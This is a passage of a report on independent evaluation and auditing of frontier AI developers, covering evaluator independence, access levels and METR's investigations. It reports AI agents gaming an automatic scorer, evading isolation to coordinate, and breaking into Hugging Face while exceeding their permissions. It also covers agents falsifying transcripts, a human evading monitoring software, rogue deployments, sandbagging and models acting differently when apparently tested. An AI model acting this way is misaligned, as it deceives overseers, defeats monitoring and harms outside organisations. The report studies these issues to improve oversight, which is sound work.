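AEF-1 shows how a small group of specialists can miss something that other fields already know. Its employment question asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who have just left the company or have an offer to join it. One evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48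 months. One more line on the AEF-1 checklist would close the gap.

The letter's conditions bind a developer only if it accepts them in a contract. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms partly match the letter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The access is narrower than the letter's fifth condition requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that the company has approved. The assessors could have refused such terms together, but each has its own agreement.

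### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mixes public and private authorship. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them more chances than other stakeholders to argue their case in detail. The workshop rules kept individual speakers' remarks anonymous.

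The final text has twelve commitments, ten of them in the safety chapter. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that this chapter applies to only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, those whose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026 either.

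Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but not the duties themselves. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

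Signatories can leave at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but it has to invite signatories to sign each new version. A developer that dislikes a stricter update could decline it and go back to proving compliance in its own way.

The Code is firmer on outside evaluation than the Frontier Model Forum's report. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. An industry respondent objected during the drafting that giving outsiders generous time, computing budgets and access went far beyond normal practice. The final version still makes independent external evaluation the default, with two exemptions. A developer can skip it if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already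 been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when judging the risk.

The second exemption could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. How much it matters depends largely on who counts as qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on that question and on what makes an evaluator independent.

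The table compares the Code with the other sources.

| Source | Time to produce a text | Main expertise | Who approves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' frameworks | As long as the company chooses | Staff who build and test the models | The company |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | Often about three years | Industry and academic experts in committee | National standards bodies, by vote |
| NIST's framework | About 18 months from first request for comments | Agency staff and public comments | NIST |
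| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Six days after the developers' promises | Evaluators and academics | Whoever signs |
| EU Code of Practice | Just over nine months | Appointed experts, with input from developers | The experts, then the Commission and AI Board |

Texts were generally finished faster when their drafters had fewer people to satisfy. The main exception is the Code, which was finished fairly quickly despite wide consultation. It had a legal deadline and a small group of authors who could settle disagreements without a vote. Government involvement doesn't guarantee speed. For example, an international network of government AI institutes began work in 2024 and completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the UK's AISI (2026).

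### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main objection to private standards is that the people who write them make value judgments, such as which risks to cover, without a public mandate. Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves, on the grounds that research on them is immature. Google DeepMind's covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Both companies gave technical reasons, but the people who might be harmed had no say in either list. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

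Even publicly appointed experts can go beyond their brief. While the EU Code was still being drafted, IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's code of practice* expressed concern that the Code might cover matters beyond the Act's requirements for these models.

Defenders of private standards reply that legislatures cannot write technical thresholds fast enough. For example, o1-mini undermined the computing threshold in California's bill in the same month that the bill was vetoed. Many governments also lack the necessary technical arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

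The reply is convincing about how to measure a danger, but less so about how much danger to accept. Comparing a standard for procedure with a standard for results shows the difference. One catastrophic outcome listed in Meta's framework is an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. A procedural standard might require developers to have an outside team test for this before release and to record what it finds. A developer could meet that standard with a model that succeeded in half its attempts. A results standard might require that the released model, with its safeguards on, succeed in no more than one attempt in a hundred.

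The results standard protects people more directly, but someone has to choose the number. It also depends on the quality of the test, because a weak testing team will make almost any model look safe. Most existing texts, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and AEF-1, avoid the choice by regulating procedure, and the EU Code asks developers to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. This makes the texts easier to agree on, but it leaves the most important value judgment with the developer. Procedural rules also invite minimal compliance. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that organisations tend to do as little as they can when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

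A public body could choose the level of risk and let specialists design the tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something like this in 1986, when it set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers could then estimate whether a plant met the goal, because they had models of how reactors fail. No frontier developer in Stelling and colleagues' study had published probability or severity estimates for its risks. A legislature could set a numerical goal for AI now, but nobody could yet show convincingly whether a model met it.

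## What outside evaluators can see and find

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can prove that a model writes working attack code, because a single success is enough. Proving that the model can't is much harder, because a more skilful prompt might have worked, or the developer might be running another version without the safety filters. Evaluators need deeper access mainly to test claims that some danger is absent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators lacked such access in December 2025 and saw only what any user could see.

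### What each kind of access adds

Through a public interface, an evaluator can run only black-box tests and sees the answers only after the developer's filters have acted on them. The results also may not hold for other users. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. If models are also more cautious with people who appear to be testers, tests will make them look safer than they are.

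Access to unreleased models lets an evaluator find a danger before customers do. Testing them with the filters off also shows what could happen if the filters failed. Unreleased models can also change an evaluator's view of how fast a company is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, its progress no longer fits a single jump with the pace otherwise unchanged, as one could argue from its public models alone.

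Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the raw records can show why a model did something, but they don't show everything. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote that they recognised the person asking, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. An evaluator may also be able to tell when a bad habit first appeared by comparing training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training.

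Internal documents let an evaluator compare what a company publishes with what it believes. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which no one could have discovered from the public version alone.

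Documents are hard to use without people who can explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Interviews can also reveal whether staff follow a written policy.

But staff can misjudge their own work. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's overall speed-up was about twofold. Both figures could be right, since someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But an evaluator who relied only on these self-reports could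 have badly overestimated the pace of development.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are loose estimates.

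| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment |
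| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; safety documents; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Undisclosed models and training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
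| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted an earlier METR review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if auditors standardized their methods and found ways to protect companies' secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

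AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology that isn't ready. To show that a company hasn't trained an undisclosed model, an auditor has to account closely for the company's computing power. Below AAL-3, auditors will probably have to take the company's word for how it used that power. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can produce proof of the work it has done, and destructive tests on sample chips to look for tampering. Secure setups that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests exist, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

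The obstacles are also organisational. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and funding from outside the company under audit. AAL-4 would probably also need governments to take part, partly because some of the information concerns national security. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. The AAL-3 date now looks optimistic, because auditors at that level must be able to interview everyone relevant, and in November 2026 OpenAI was still choosing which employees Apollo Research could speak to.

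At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The company may use a riskier model internally, or may change a filter the week after the test. Its public product may be well protected while thieves can reach the files that contain the model. In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, so even a thorough audit of its public products would have missed that model.

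### Four developers in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an attempt to assess whole companies. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

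METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It studied means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

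METR drew its evidence on motive largely from real incidents, including public ones, others that companies had reported privately, and cheating it had caught in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

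To assess opportunity, METR reviewed the companies' monitoring, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The researcher could get around it with modest effort, though METR thought the models of the time would find this very hard.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

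Tests of a single model could not have supported a conclusion this broad, but parts of it depend on trusting the companies. METR thought that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Checking that claim would require access to training records. Companies could also leave the exercise without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

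### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face instead. OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents therefore looked for ways to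 trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check their records for cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Hugging Face could see from its own systems that someone had broken in. It took the agents' reasoning records to establish why.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice in August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some of the same ones. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity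 on the board. It substantially expanded and revised its report after the extra visits, which suggests that two days would not have been enough.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not question the main model involved or run new experiments on it. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). So METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but one left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard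 to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. The transcripts were also slightly unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of them as experiments.

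The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because investigators could compare the message board with the transcripts. Accounts of what particular agents were trying to do are less reliable. METR thinks careful human researchers would have avoided most of the errors made by the AI agents that helped with the investigation, but that it could not have done the work in the available time without those agents.

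OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. These did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators explained the attack in unusual detail but left open whether something similar could happen again.

### The pace of development at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a longer stay. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

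METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

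METR estimated that the rate for "well-specified tasks" was about twice the earlier one, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

The cause is harder to establish than the rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but nobody can test this by rerunning the year without AI assistance. METR also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress significantly within 12 months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's view had changed during the assessment and that METR said it might have missed some bottlenecks.

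The findings may matter for Anthropic's own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was also one of the Hugging Face investigators, compared the report with Anthropic's safety framework. According to thezvi, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own reading, but an auditor would formally make the same kind of comparison with a stated standard.

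Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning. Anthropic received a full report of about 100 pages and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

This investigation came closest of METR's three to an AAL-2 audit, because it lasted for months and drew on internal records and interviews. But METR measured only the speed of Anthropic's research, while an AAL-2 audit would also have to test the company's safeguards and keep monitoring for changes.

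### How many people can do this work

Few organisations do such work, and most are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Apollo Research and Transluce are also small. Vals AI, a company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

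The leading developers employ thousands of people. OpenAI and Anthropic raised an average of roughly $90 billion each in venture capital in 2026. METR's $71 million is less than 0.1% of that average.

The assessment of Anthropic took about six person-months and covered one question. Stein and colleagues estimated that thoroughly testing a single high-risk model would take 40 to 400 person-months. At the upper end, that would occupy METR's whole staff, including the people who don't run tests, for at least eight months.

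Money won't quickly produce experienced evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. This may be too strict, since an auditor can examine a sample of a company's work. But a team with no experience of large training runs would struggle to choose the right sample or recognise a misleading answer.

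Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors. Large commercial firms may also help. Anthropic has announced that it will embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and how its models behave. Accenture can probably add staff much faster than METR can, although few of those staff are likely to have trained a frontier model.

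Evaluators also need computing power. In six days at OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of credits to run the models that read the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit includes that amount in its range. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the limits on how fast the investigators could use them. Without that help, the investigators would have had more evidence than they could analyse.

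### When the test causes the damage

To find out the worst a model can do, testers often give it real tools, switch off its filters and let it work for a long time. Each of these steps makes the model more dangerous if it gets out of the test environment.

OpenAI's ExploitGym run combined several such conditions. The company had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol from dangerous cyber work. METR thinks these filters would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once and shared a software store that was not designed to keep users apart. The impossible tasks gave many of the agents a reason to keep looking for a way to cheat.

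Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Several of the year's misconfigured tests involved Irregular, an outside contractor. A misconfigured test can cause harm even if the model follows its instructions. If testers tell a model to attack a target and accidentally leave a route to the open internet, it may treat a real company as part of the exercise. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, as their reasoning records show.

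Public evaluators face the same hazard. METR cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing.

Deeper access brings responsibilities for evaluators, because one who holds an unreleased model with its filters off can do far more damage by mistake than one with a customer account. When a developer supplies the model and a contractor builds the test, each may assume the other has checked the network, so their agreement should specify who checks it. METR wants companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious cases. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review those investigations, The Decoder reports.

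### What evaluators can verify now

With the access some developers already give, evaluators can verify that a specific version of a model has a dangerous ability. They can repeat a developer's tests to see whether they get the same results, and compare a public safety report with the private evidence behind it. They can reconstruct an incident if the developer has kept good records and hands them over. They can also measure how fast a company's benchmark scores are rising, although the result depends heavily on the method, as the 1.1 to 2.9 range at Anthropic shows.

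A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to verify. A failed test may mean that the model can't do the task, that the testers weren't skilled enough, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Auditors at AAL-2 would look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal workings, but Brundage and colleagues still class it as difficult to detect.

Evaluators also have difficulty showing that a model behaves the same way outside a test. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's work when the model has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past use don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. Samples could reveal that a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, but evaluators would still need tests to look for dangers that haven't yet appeared. Steinhardt also says the field doesn't really know how to solve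 the problem of models that adapt to their users.

Even a sound result can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, its filters or the tools it can use. An auditor can check that the model under test is the one customers are using, but has to repeat that check regularly.

Evaluators are least able to verify that a company has no other dangerous models. Because Anthropic gave METR data on several models that the public had never seen, METR could include them in its estimate. If a developer left a model off its list, an evaluator working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 would probably not find out.

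## Who chooses, pays and restricts the evaluators

A developer can bias an audit by choosing who conducts it, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance that the developer's safeguards fail at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. If the developer asks all five for their views and then hires the most optimistic, the public sees only the 2% estimate, although the average is 5%.

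Once hired, an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the developer's favour. The developer can also set the terms of access so that even an accurate report misses the worst problems. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

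Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. METR still needs these companies' permission. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also lists three evaluations it did without any company's involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

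METR has published findings critical of developers, such as its conclusion that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating. But readers can't see what an evaluator left out to stay on good terms with a developer, so published criticism doesn't show how much evaluators' dependence on developers distorts their findings. Measuring that requires comparing auditors who depend on the firm they audit with auditors who don't.

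### The Gujarat trial

The best such comparison comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator on 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

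The new system changed several things at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers carried out back-checks, in which they repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only at the factories under the new one, so a difference in skill can't explain the result.

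Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the normal variation between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely and could close factories. More honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had been unable to act on them.

The trial is strong evidence for the package but can't show how much each part contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if the auditors hadn't also expected someone to repeat their readings.

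Some of this applies to frontier AI. Like the Gujarat factories, developers choose their evaluators, work with the same ones repeatedly and can drop them. But AI evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest teams may disagree, whereas an engineer can check a factory audit by returning to the chimney and measuring the same pollutant with the same instrument. There are also only a few frontier developers and not many more organisations able to examine them, while Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a large market of auditors.

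The motives also differ. An auditor in Gujarat could earn a living by reporting convenient numbers. Many AI evaluators chose the work because they worry about the technology, so fabrication on the Gujarat scale seems unlikely. They are more likely to accept a narrow question or soften their wording to keep their access. The 80% figure therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much a similar reform would improve AI evaluations.

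### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and buy the most favourable rating. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

The credit rating failures are weaker evidence about incentives than the Gujarat trial, because the agencies' models were also wrong. The models underestimated how likely house prices were to fall across the whole country at once, and an honest agency using them would have made many of the same mistakes. Evaluators of frontier AI could face both problems, since developers can shop around for an evaluator and the methods are immature. Their errors may also take longer to discover. Defaults exposed the bad ratings within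 a few years, but an evaluator who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may look competent until it happens.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the partners who managed the account. A client's small share of a large firm's revenue is therefore poor evidence that the people doing the audit are independent.

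Accenture is the closest parallel to Andersen among the current evaluators. It announced in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Anthropic's Claude models, and its AI business, Faculty, now evaluates those models. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work, but a harsh report might put a much larger commercial relationship at risk. METR sells Anthropic nothing, so this part of the Andersen case doesn't apply to it.

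### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This would rule out some of these conflicts. In the same announcement, on 15 October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of employees.

The negotiations had been difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions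 and limits on access.

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Among them, Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. METR's part of the programme focuses on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
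| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team size | Six | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks | Not reported |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating; approved models and documents | Models' internal workings during training |
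| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Payment | METR takes no fee | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; fee not reported | METR takes no fee | Fee not reported | Fee not reported |
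| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | Some findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the five for an outsider judging whether to believe the findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to keep METR in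 particular.

METR is also the only evaluator on those terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio is therefore reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand its access, though this may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner.

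The heavy redactions in METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research don't show how the new terms work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended them, said the work on the report began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat. A better test will come when METR's embedded team wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

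### OpenAI's September pledge

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of that month, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that meaningful outside testing needs evaluators with the same access as employees.

Under the weaker terms accepted seven weeks later, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. But intellectual property is a broad category at an AI company, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI was protecting a genuine secret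 or hiding an unfavourable finding.

METR got less than it had asked for as well. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, Mother Jones reports. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). An evaluator who can read those messages may find problems that nobody thought to mention in an interview.

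OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her claim seems fair, though incomplete. The list of resources includes source code, training data and checkpoints, which outside evaluators have seldom seen.

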